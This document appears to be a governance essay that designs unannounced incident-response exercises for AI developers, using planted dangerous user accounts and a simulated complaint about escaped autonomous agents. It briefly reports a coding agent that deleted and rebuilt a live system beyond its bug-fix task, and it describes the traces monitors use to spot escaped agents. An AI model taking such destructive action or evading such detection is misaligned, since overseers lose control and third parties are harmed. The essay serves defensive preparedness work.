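Every message that leaves the company begins and ends with the word "EXERCISE" and includes a reference number and a phone number for the control team, which can confirm that the case is invented. In Part A, the responders can't add this label because they don't know the case is a test. After they hand over the report, the employee on the control team adds the label and keeps the unlabelled original for the evaluators. In Part B, the responders label their own messages once they know it is a test, and a missing label counts as a failure, as it does at nuclear plants.

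### Part A: planted accounts

Part A is a two-week functional exercise on live systems. The testers open eighteen accounts. Six belong to invented users whom police officers and threat-assessment specialists would want to hear about. Each has a harmless counterpart who writes in a similar tone, and the other six accounts are unrelated decoys. The organisers do not warn the reviewers. If the company's filters miss an account for a week, the control team places an alert in the queue and the evaluators record the miss.

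The examples in *AI Security Priorities* are model theft, attacks through malicious inputs and compromised training, all of which target the developer's own systems. Part A applies the same kind of exercise to customers who might hurt other people. The agenda proposes these exercises as a project for the field, so it offers no evidence about how well they work.

The following invented log concerns one of the six dangerous users, who writes about attacking his former workplace. The specialists agreed beforehand that his first session justified a report to the police, so the log starts there. If the evidence built up over several days, the evaluators would also record when the specialists thought there was enough for a report.

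| Time | Hours elapsed | Event | Evaluators' note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | First seeded session | The user names the workplace and describes a plan |
| Monday 15:00 | 6 | Automated flag | The alert joins the ordinary queue |
| Tuesday 11:00 | 26 | Human review | The night contractor worked on the newest alerts first and did not reach this one |
| Tuesday 17:00 | 32 | Incident declared | The reviewer's manager was in meetings until late afternoon. Staff close the account |
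| Wednesday 10:00 | 49 | Decision to notify | The lawyer on call asked to wait until the leaders met in the morning |
| Thursday 12:00 | 75 | Mock report sent | Two teams each thought the other was writing it. The receiving desk replies within minutes |

The notes are as important as the times. Without them, the company might hire more reviewers to shorten the twenty hours before the human review, when it could instead change the order in which reviewers open alerts. The evaluators should write the notes during the exercise and check them with staff at the replay, because people tend to remember their delays as more reasonable than they were.

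The full log would record when a reviewer dismissed or escalated each decoy, and when anyone began to suspect a test. A reviewer who has guessed that the angry former employee is invented may still handle the case properly, but her speed is weaker evidence of how quickly she would respond on a normal day.

### Part B: a complaint from another company

Part B begins with an email from an outsider, which is how a developer may first learn of a real escape. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how people outside AI companies could detect that an AI system was out of control. It rates unexpected connections to outside systems as a valuable sign that is hard to see from public sources and easier with access to private data. A victim usually sees only its own end of the connection, while the developer has records of the other end but may have no reason to check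 them.

The organisers choose a real test run that the company can pause without much disruption, and add traces to its logs that match the complaint. The complaint comes from an invented hosting company, whose mailbox the control team reads.

| Time | Inject | What the evaluators watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14:00 | A decoy company complains about activity that matches nothing in the logs | Whether staff check before they reply |
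| Saturday 22:00 | The hosting company writes to the developer's public security address about a swarm of automated intruders | Whether the person on duty passes the message on |
| Sunday 02:00 | It writes again, with exact times and the name of a server | Whether anyone compares these with the weekend's tests |
| Sunday 08:00 | A colleague briefed by the control team points out, correctly, that the company approved the test | Whether staff stop investigating |
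| Sunday 13:00 | New log entries suggest that the agents also reached one of the hosting company's customers | Whom the staff decide to tell |
| Sunday 17:00 | A journalist asks for a comment | Whether the victims hear before the public does |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The control team reveals the cause | Whether earlier messages separated facts from guesses |

The control team announces the exercise once someone with the authority to pause the run has decided whether to pause it, or at noon on Sunday if nobody has. If the complaint is still unread by then, the control team gives it to the head of incident response and the evaluators record the failure. After the announcement, the staff know that the victims are invented, which probably makes warning them easier. Part A is therefore the better test of whether the company's leaders are willing to tell outsiders, while Part B shows whether the staff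 can work out what to say and to whom.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a useful timetable for the early decisions. In the first six hours, the company saves its logs, records which model versions were involved, pauses access where possible, and keeps what it has observed separate from what it thinks happened. Its preliminary report then ranks the possible explanations, gives a confidence level for each conclusion, and preserves disagreements among the investigators. The evaluators in Part B can check each of these, for instance by seeing whether someone rebuilds a server before saving the evidence on it.

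The later part of the timetable suits Part B less well. Xiyue has officials decide between the 24th and 48th hours whether to give technical details to the people who maintain the affected software. The hosting company needs some help much earlier, so in Part B the staff should send a first reply as soon as they find matching traces. The reply can leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings. A good reply would give the times of the activity and the systems involved, and state whether the agents are still running.

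Keeping the cause hidden until Tuesday will frustrate the staff, but it makes the exercise more useful. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, players first learned of a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker, and found out only in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred responses varied widely depending on whom they blamed, and were sometimes incompatible. At an AI developer, it makes sense to save the logs, pause the run and reply to the complainant whether the agents escaped, someone stole their credentials or the complainant is partly mistaken. Part B tests whether staff take these steps without first agreeing on the cause.

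The organisers also need to choose the traces in the logs with care. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought that doing far more than a task requires, or using great sophistication for a trivial purpose, was a good sign of an autonomous agent. Activity that continues day and night is a weaker sign, because it is easy to imitate. These judgements come from only fourteen interviews, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework on real incidents, which they say is because none had been confirmed. Their paper is dated 23 June 2026, eighteen days before the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers can now check the framework against that attack. Until they do, the organisers should base most of the traces on real escapes, because if the staff miss a trace that comes only from the experts' list, the list may be at fault.

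*Signals in the Noise* also describes a good borderline case. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. The agent was apparently using access it legitimately had. An invented incident like this could serve as a second decoy in Part B. Staff should treat it as serious, but they do not need to look for victims of a break-in.

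Nobody appears to have tested the two-part design as a whole, either. Xiyue presents the timetable as an early-stage proposal and asks for criticism. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* sketches a programme of exercises between attackers and defenders to validate its own system, but does not report running them. Other industries have long used the hidden date, the control team and the label on messages. The people running the first few exercises would still have to work out how to write a convincing dangerous user, and how to plant traces of an escape without confusing a later investigation.

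### When to stop

Any member of the control team can suspend the exercise alone. The team should do so if:

- a real incident needs the same responders, or real alerts start to wait noticeably longer than usual
- a message without the exercise label has reached a real authority, company or journalist, or is about to
- responders are about to take a costly step that the organisers did not plan for, such as pausing a different training run or cutting off real customers
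- planted conversations or log entries turn up where they could mislead someone, for example in training data or in a real investigation
- a member of staff is seriously distressed

The control team does not always have to tell everyone that the incident is simulated. If an engineer is about to shut down the wrong run, it may be enough to tell her and ask her to keep it secret. But if a reviewer believes that people are about to die and her managers won't listen, the team should tell her at once, even if that ends the test of her managers. The evaluators keep the results up to that point.

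A company might be tempted to stop an exercise because it is going badly, so the outside referee should record the reason for each suspension, and the after-action report should include it.

### Scarce responders

One objection to exercises is that few people are good at handling incidents, and an exercise takes them away from real ones. This is partly true. A rough estimate with invented numbers gives some idea of the time involved. If reviewers receive 200 alerts a day, they see 2,800 in two weeks, and the eighteen planted accounts add about 0.6 percent. The six dangerous cases might each take ten hours of other people's time, and Part B might occupy fifteen people for twelve hours. That makes 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person, plus the organisers' time.

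For a large developer, the exercise is worth the modest resources it takes, because it can reveal that nobody had agreed who writes to the police. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness among all their priorities, and exercises are one of the projects suggested in that category. But the ranking reflects opinion and covers much more than exercises.

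The total also doesn't show the more serious problem, which is that Part B uses up many of those hours in one weekend. An engineer who has been awake since two in the morning for an exercise will be less useful if a real escape happens on Sunday night. A large company should keep some responders out of Part B as a reserve. A smaller company may have nobody to spare, and could instead plant two or three accounts and discuss the complaint around a table. Organisations could also save time by adding scenarios with autonomous agents to the security exercises they already hold, as Bollinger and colleagues suggest.

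Other regulators have limited the burden of exercises in several ways. In 1992, a Virginia power company petitioned the NRC to require the large nuclear exercise every two years instead of every year, which is now the rule. The law limits how many surprise exercises the Coast Guard can run, though according to U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 116/19* (2019), commanders had to run as many as it allowed. During the pandemic, U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 107/20* (2020) left exercises to local commanders' discretion. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness and Response* describes a faster process for nuclear operators who needed an exemption from their exercises.

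An AI developer should be able to postpone an exercise for similar reasons. OpenAI would have had a good reason in September 2026, when it was searching old test runs and warning the organisations its agents had affected. But a company with many incidents will always be busy, and it probably needs the practice most. A postponement should therefore come with a new date, and the outside referee should have to agree to any second postponement. Waiting also makes sense if the company has not yet fixed the problems the last exercise found, since a new exercise would mostly find them again.

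### Scenarios that a company can pass

Another objection is that a company which writes its own scenario will write one it can pass. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-46* describes something close to this at a nuclear fuel facility, which was planning an exercise with a scenario its players already knew. The facility had deliberately included the scenario in a training handout for members of its emergency organisation. Inspectors would have learned little from watching the exercise, though the managers may have considered the handout good preparation.

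The problem is worse when the company also judges the result. According to Witt O'Brien's, a consultancy, operators evaluate and certify their own performance in the routine oil-spill exercises they run themselves. Self-certification may be adequate for practice, but it would not persuade an outsider that an AI developer can tell when someone else's complaint is about its own agents.

Nuclear plants still write their own scenarios, but the NRC reviews them before the large exercise. A scenario has to differ enough from those of the previous two years, and the NRC keeps it confidential until the exercise is over. Inspectors also note whether a plant repeats a whole scenario. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses but are less effective against a scenario that is new, secret and easy. A reviewer can see that such a scenario tests the right skills but may not know which variation the plant's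 staff would find hard.

AI developers could go further by having outsiders write a library of about twelve scenarios based on incidents at several companies. The control team would check them all for safety and remove anything that could damage a live system. The outside referee would then choose one at random. A company that trained its staff for all twelve would not really be cheating, because the staff would have learned to handle twelve kinds of incident. The writers would need to replace several scenarios each year so that companies did not end up training only for a fixed list.

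Outsiders do not know everything that makes a scenario hard. An employee may know that one type of alert goes to a mailbox nobody reads, or that the only person who understands a certain system is on holiday in August. The referee should therefore interview a few night staff and recent leavers in confidence, and ask which incident they would least want on their shift. The company could veto their suggestions for safety reasons, but would have to give the referee written reasons.

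## How the results should be evaluated

Whether an exercise looks like a success depends on what the evaluators count. Health officials in New York have run several series of unannounced drills in which actors pretending to be infectious patients walk into clinics and hospitals. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that community health centres succeeded in 49 of 50 drills. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) found that staff in hospital emergency departments succeeded in 74 of 95, or 78 percent. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60 percent success rate across 73 drills in the latest series, which covered New York, New Jersey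 and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

These figures do not show that the health centres were the best prepared, because their drills used a looser definition of success. Their staff passed if they gave the actor a mask or referred him to the medical team, while the other two series required both a mask and isolation from other patients. In the latest series, staff offered a mask in 82 percent of the drills, so at least 82 percent would have passed under the looser definition. No series required staff to warn anyone outside the building to pass. In the latest series, staff notified the health department, or planned to, in only about half of the drills.

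An AI company's exercise should therefore have several separate measures, which the evaluators define before it starts.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Dangerous planted cases that the company recognised without help, divided by all dangerous planted cases |
| False alarms | Decoys that staff reported to an outside authority, divided by all decoys |
| Time | Hours from each step to the next, and from the first sign to the report |
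| Decision | Decisions that match the specialists' advance judgement, divided by all decisions that staff had a chance to make |
| Notification | Required facts that the message gave correctly, divided by all required facts |
| Repairs | Faults that the company fixed on time and that did not recur in a retest, divided by all faults due for repair |

Part A of the exercise described above has only six dangerous users and twelve decoys, so evaluators should write "four of six" instead of "67 percent", which sounds more precise than it is. They should also record when a reviewer shows a decoy to her manager, but not count it as a false alarm, because this takes the company only a few minutes, whereas a report to the police may do much more damage to a harmless person.

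Response times are misleading if evaluators leave out the cases that staff never handled. Kyaw and colleagues give a median of 11 minutes for isolating the patient, but only for the 52 drills in which staff isolated anyone. If the other 21 drills count as slower than all of these, the median for the whole series is between 11 and about 19 minutes. Similarly, a company that found one planted account within an hour and missed five would appear very fast. Evaluators should list the missed cases next to the times.

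When scoring notifications, evaluators should count a plain statement that the company does not yet know something as correct, and a guess presented as fact as an error. Some errors are serious enough that a single one should fail the whole message. For example, a report to the police that names the wrong city for a threat should fail even if the other nine of its ten facts are correct.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes four measures for its exercises: time to triage, mitigation uptake, compromise dwell time and disclosure quality. It does not define them, so two evaluators could score the same exercise differently. Time to triage and dwell time (presumably how long the attacker or escaped model keeps its access) would both fit under the time measure above, and disclosure quality is close to the notification measure. None of the four covers false alarms or repairs, although the paper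 says that the results should lead to changes in the response plans.

Mitigation uptake is a useful addition because it could cover what happens after the warning arrives. In Part B, for example, evaluators could check whether the hosting company would have had enough information to shut the agents out. The paper also proposes comparing responses under its system with those under current practice. That would show whether the system helped, which a good score alone cannot show.

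### Scoring the planted account

In the invented log of the angry former employee, the company would score well for accuracy because its filter flagged him without help, staff recognised the danger, and the leaders decided to tell the police. Its response times are less impressive, and whether it met a time limit depends on when timing began.

| Clock starts at | Hours until the mock report | 72-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
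|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| Automated flag | 69 | Met | Missed |
| Human review | 49 | Met | Missed |
| Declaration of an incident | 43 | Met | Missed |
| Decision to notify | 26 | Met | Missed |

The limits come from the American reporting laws, which would not cover this user but are still useful for comparison. A company that wanted to pass could start a 72-hour clock when the flag was raised and truthfully say that it had met the limit with three hours to spare.

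The main figure should be the 75 hours from the first session to the report, because the specialists had agreed that the first session already justified a report. To the police and the people at the workplace, it makes no difference how much of the delay came before the company noticed. The evaluators also need the separate intervals to judge the reviewer fairly, since she could not have acted before the alert reached her queue. It took 6 hours for the session to be flagged, another 20 for the review, 6 for the declaration, 17 for the decision and 26 for the report.

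The longest delay came after everyone had agreed what to do, when two teams each thought the other was writing the report. The four measures in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* might miss this delay. Triage ended after 26 hours, and staff ended the user's access after 32 by closing the account. The measures would capture the remaining 43 hours only if evaluators treated lateness as part of disclosure quality.

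The log records when the report arrived but not what was in it. To score the notification, evaluators would need the message and the receiving officer's note of what she would have done next.

### How little a few passes prove

Suppose that a company fails a certain kind of case with probability *p*, and that the cases are independent. The probability that it passes *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

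upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were any higher, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Passes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |

A company that holds one exercise a year, with one case in each, could pass four years in a row even if it would fail more than half of such cases. Four passes are some evidence of competence and do not make so high a failure rate likely, but they cannot rule it out. Even the health centres' 49 successes in 50 drills are compatible with a failure rate of about 9 percent, if the drills were independent.

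Decisions within one exercise are usually not independent. One tired reviewer may see three of the six planted accounts, one manager may be away for all six, and one broken filter could hide them all. An early mistake also affects later steps. In the emergency departments that Foote and colleagues studied, staff masked and isolated the patient in 88 percent of the drills in which they had asked about travel, but in 21 percent of the others.

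A company that passes ten exercises with six dangerous cases each has 60 passes if the cases are independent, and the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 5 percent. If the six cases in an exercise always succeed or fail together, it effectively has 10 passes, and the bound is 26 percent. The right bound is probably in between, and spreading the cases over different weeks, shifts and reviewers brings it closer to 5 percent.

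Separate exercises may be much closer to independent. Foote and colleagues report 21 failed drills, and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least one. If nearly every hospital had two drills, as the totals suggest, and failures were random, about 19 hospitals would have failed at least once. So passing one drill was apparently a poor predictor of passing the other. This calculation is rough, but it is a reason not to call an AI company "prepared" after one successful exercise.

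The formula also applies only to cases like the ones in the exercise. Sixty passes in cases where users describe their plans openly would provide very little evidence about how a developer handles users who hint at them.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

The evidence that exercises help in real emergencies is limited. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) call it an underdeveloped area of research in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*. They reviewed fifteen studies to learn how to design better exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and many relied on what participants or organisers thought of it. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

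Part of the reason is that large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that this limits how much researchers can use statistics to find out what predicts a good response.

Two months before the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, health services in the city held a tabletop exercise and an operations-based one, which included a simulated suicide bombing at the airport. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed health workers who had responded to attacks in 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and many credited having recently practised the casualty plan.

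Skryabina and colleagues describe this as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That seems too strong, because the main measures were people's own opinions, given months later. Staff were also not assigned to the exercises at random, and those who attended may already have been more experienced. But the accounts are specific enough to be believable. People said they followed a plan they had just practised and helped colleagues who hadn't practised it.

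The evidence is better for resuscitation, a narrower task. After one children's cardiac unit began holding practice sessions, its teams gave adrenaline sooner in both simulated and real cardiac arrests, and more patients survived. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports these results, along with the mixed results of earlier studies in children's hospitals. Other changes in the unit could also explain some of the improvement. Still, the hospital could check its exercises against real events because cardiac arrests happen fairly often. AI companies may be able to do the same, given how many escapes OpenAI has disclosed. They could compare how long staff take to escalate planted cases and real ones.

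The most rigorous evidence concerns a different kind of exercise, in which employers send their staff fake phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into clicking a harmful link). *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisers randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails, drawn from a set of ten, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. Anyone who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group.

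The training made little difference. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points below the control group's, which was statistically significant but tiny compared with the effect of which email people received. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between failing and how recently an employee had completed the annual security course.

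One reason is that few people paid attention to the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In any one month, most employees did not click and so received no lesson. By the end, 56 percent had clicked at least once.

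This is a good reason to doubt that an AI company can improve its reviewers by planting accounts and showing a web page to anyone who misses one. It is much weaker evidence against a full incident exercise, where staff spend hours on a case and then discuss it with the people who wrote it. The study also did not test the effect of repairing an organisation's procedures. A company can settle in an afternoon who should write to the police, even if nobody becomes more skilful.

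But exercises do not always reveal such faults. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries which had practised together said this improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Yet participants gave exercises their lowest rating for identifying key gaps. Participants are not ideal judges of this, since they may not know which gaps an exercise missed. These findings still suggest that talking through an emergency can help people work together without showing them much about what is not working.

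### Teaching and testing

The phishing results also show how easily a company could think its staff had improved when the test had only become easier. If it planted vague threats one year and explicit ones the next, its detection rate would rise even if its staff were no better at detecting misuse. To prevent this mistake, the organisers could include some cases of known difficulty in every exercise. They could measure a case's difficulty by giving it to reviewers elsewhere, then keep the case secret so that they can reuse it.

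A large company could measure the effect of training directly. It could randomly choose half of its review teams to practise in the spring, plant the same kinds of cases with all the teams in the summer, and then train the other half. Six cases would be far too few to detect a modest improvement, so this method would suit frequent misuse tests better than an annual weekend exercise. For model escapes, where perhaps a dozen people are ever on call, a company will probably have to rely on judgement.

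Participants should be taught only after their performance has been measured. In the drills that Kyaw and colleagues describe, each facility's coordinator received a one-page handout on bird flu after scheduling the drill but before it took place, and the organisers encouraged facilities to train their staff. This was a sensible way to prepare hospitals for bird flu, but it may have made the results better than they would have been on an ordinary day.

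The company should tell staff which exercises are for practice and which will be scored, but not when a scored exercise will take place. UC San Diego Health promised its employees that their phishing results would not affect their jobs. Reviewers at an AI company would need the same promise, or they would have good reason to warn one another about exercises.

### Cheating and advance notice

Managers also have good reasons to cheat, as the US Department of Energy discovered at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In June 2003, guards defended the plant against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the site's manager became suspicious when they won all four. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirms that two participants had been allowed to watch the computer simulations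 the day before, and concludes that the results were tainted.

Several current and former guards told the inspectors that such things had gone on since the mid-1980s. They said that managers had revealed which wall the attackers would choose, swapped weaker guards for better ones, and kept extra guards on standby. Some guards had reportedly put tape or mud over the sensors that recorded when they had been shot. The inspectors considered these accounts credible but could not find documents to support them, and the two employees accused of involvement denied it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* confirms that in 2012 guards also received a security test in advance, with the answers.

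An AI company could cheat in similar ways by putting its best analyst on the weekend shift or by asking reviewers to look out for workplace threats. Y-12's contractor eventually found a good way to prevent substitutions. It took a "snapshot" of where the guards were at a given moment and started the exercise with those people in those places. An AI company's control team could secretly copy the duty roster a month before the exercise and ask about any later changes.

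The organisers should also write down beforehand how well they expect the company to do. A surprisingly good result is a reason to check who opened the scenario files, though it doesn't prove cheating. At Y-12, people might not have questioned the result without the computer's prediction.

Another remedy is to make it visible when a company's scenarios are too easy. For its risk measures, which are separate from exercise results, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes that companies publish both their internal figure and one calculated by standard rules, with outside audits and penalties for misreporting. The same approach would work for exercises. If a company detected all the planted cases it had written itself but only half of those from a shared library, that would suggest its own cases were easier.

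Announcing the date of an exercise can also improve the results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* tracks a hospital before and after an inspection that it knew was coming. Its performance rose beforehand and dropped immediately afterwards. The trend then worsened significantly on 48 percent of the measures and improved on 4 percent, although some of the benefit seems to have lasted. The study covered only one hospital, and many of its scores were already high.

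Unannounced tests do not always reveal more, however. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a Danish trial found that unannounced inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting problems. This may be because inspectors look at many things a hospital cannot change in a few weeks. An AI developer could more easily get its reviewers to open alerts promptly for a weekend, so I expect announcing the date to affect the results of an incident exercise more.

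### Who should judge

A company should not choose and pay the people who judge it. The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants reduced their pollution.

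An evaluator who wanted to please an AI company would have more room to be generous than someone checking pollution, because pollution can be measured again and a decision about a dangerous user is harder to check. For example, the evaluator could accept that a case the company missed was badly written. To reduce this risk, AI companies could pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since an evaluator may hope to work for the company later.

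Evaluators need to be consistent as well as independent. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, regularly sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake bombs and guns. Local staff ran some of the tests, and headquarters staff repeated the same ones as a check. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the TSA office responsible for the tests could not ensure the quality of the results. The TSA then reviewed the results and found that neither group's were reliable enough for a national analysis. It replaced both sets of tests with ones run by specially trained teams, using standard test objects and a detailed guide.

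Two evaluators should each score every decision and notification before comparing notes. If they often disagree, the scoring rules are too vague. Ideally, they would read the staff's messages without knowing whether the case was a decoy, because it is hard to judge a cautious decision fairly after learning that the user was dangerous. The evaluators who watch the exercise will usually know, so other people would have to score the messages.

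### Deadlines instead of a pass mark

With six dangerous cases, a pass mark would mostly measure luck, though it has the advantage that everyone understands it. If a company had to handle all six correctly to pass, a good company that handles 95 percent of such cases correctly would fail about a quarter of the time, and a mediocre one that handles 80 percent correctly would pass about a quarter of the time.

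A pass can also hide what went wrong. Kyaw and colleagues counted a drill as successful even if staff were slow, and fewer than half of the masked or isolated patients met the time targets. The targets seem reasonable, because Foote and colleagues had adopted them after measuring how long emergency departments took. AI companies could likewise use their first few exercises to find out what is achievable. But if every company is slow, a target based on their results would make slowness the standard, so the police and others who receive the reports should have a say in it.

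It is more useful to give each fault an owner and a deadline, as banks do in their remediation plans, though even this can fail. From 2015, the TSA's covert testers submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, it took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. After GAO criticised this, the TSA required its managers to name an owner and draw up a plan within 60 days. It also began to review progress every quarter and to refer missed deadlines to its leaders.

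An AI company should be able to move faster, since it can replace a wrong telephone number the same day, though training reviewers or rebuilding a monitoring system may take months. Someone should then test each repair. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services keep learning the same lessons from exercises and real incidents, which suggests that they often write a lesson down without acting on it. The retest should use a new case with the same underlying difficulty, because staff will remember the old one.

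A few faults are serious enough to justify an immediate consequence even if the exercise has no pass mark. If nobody at the company can pause a dangerous run at night, the company should not start another run until somebody can. One failure is enough evidence of such a fault, because the evaluators have seen the gap directly and do not need to estimate how often it occurs.

### What to publish

The reasons for keeping banks' test results confidential apply to AI developers too. People who want to misuse a model could use even the detection rate alone to estimate how likely they are to get away with it. Newspapers would also rank companies by their scores, even though the difference between detecting five cases out of six and all six means almost nothing.

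The case for publishing the results is that companies and regulators may otherwise do nothing. The TSA's weaknesses went unfixed for years while few outsiders could have known about them. If every result is secret, a company can claim that it "regularly tests its response", and nobody can tell whether it failed every test.

GAO found a reasonable compromise. It issued a classified report in January 2019 and a public version in April. The public version omits the detection rates and the details of screening procedures, but discloses that the TSA had not resolved the nine weaknesses. By June, the TSA had set deadlines. The agency had also seen the classified report, so publicity may not have been the reason, but it apparently did no harm.

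AI companies could publish how long each step after recognition took, such as the 43 hours between the declaration and the mock report. This would embarrass a slow company without helping anyone avoid its monitoring. They could also publish the number of cases, decoys and false alarms. With each score, they should give the upper bound or a similar range so readers can see how uncertain it is.

Results that show what a company's monitoring missed could go to the regulator first. They could become public, without the technical details, once the repair has passed a retest. If the company misses the repair deadline, the regulator could publish that fact and the general type of fault. This would give the company a reason to finish its repairs, and a regulator that said nothing about a missed deadline would have to explain why.
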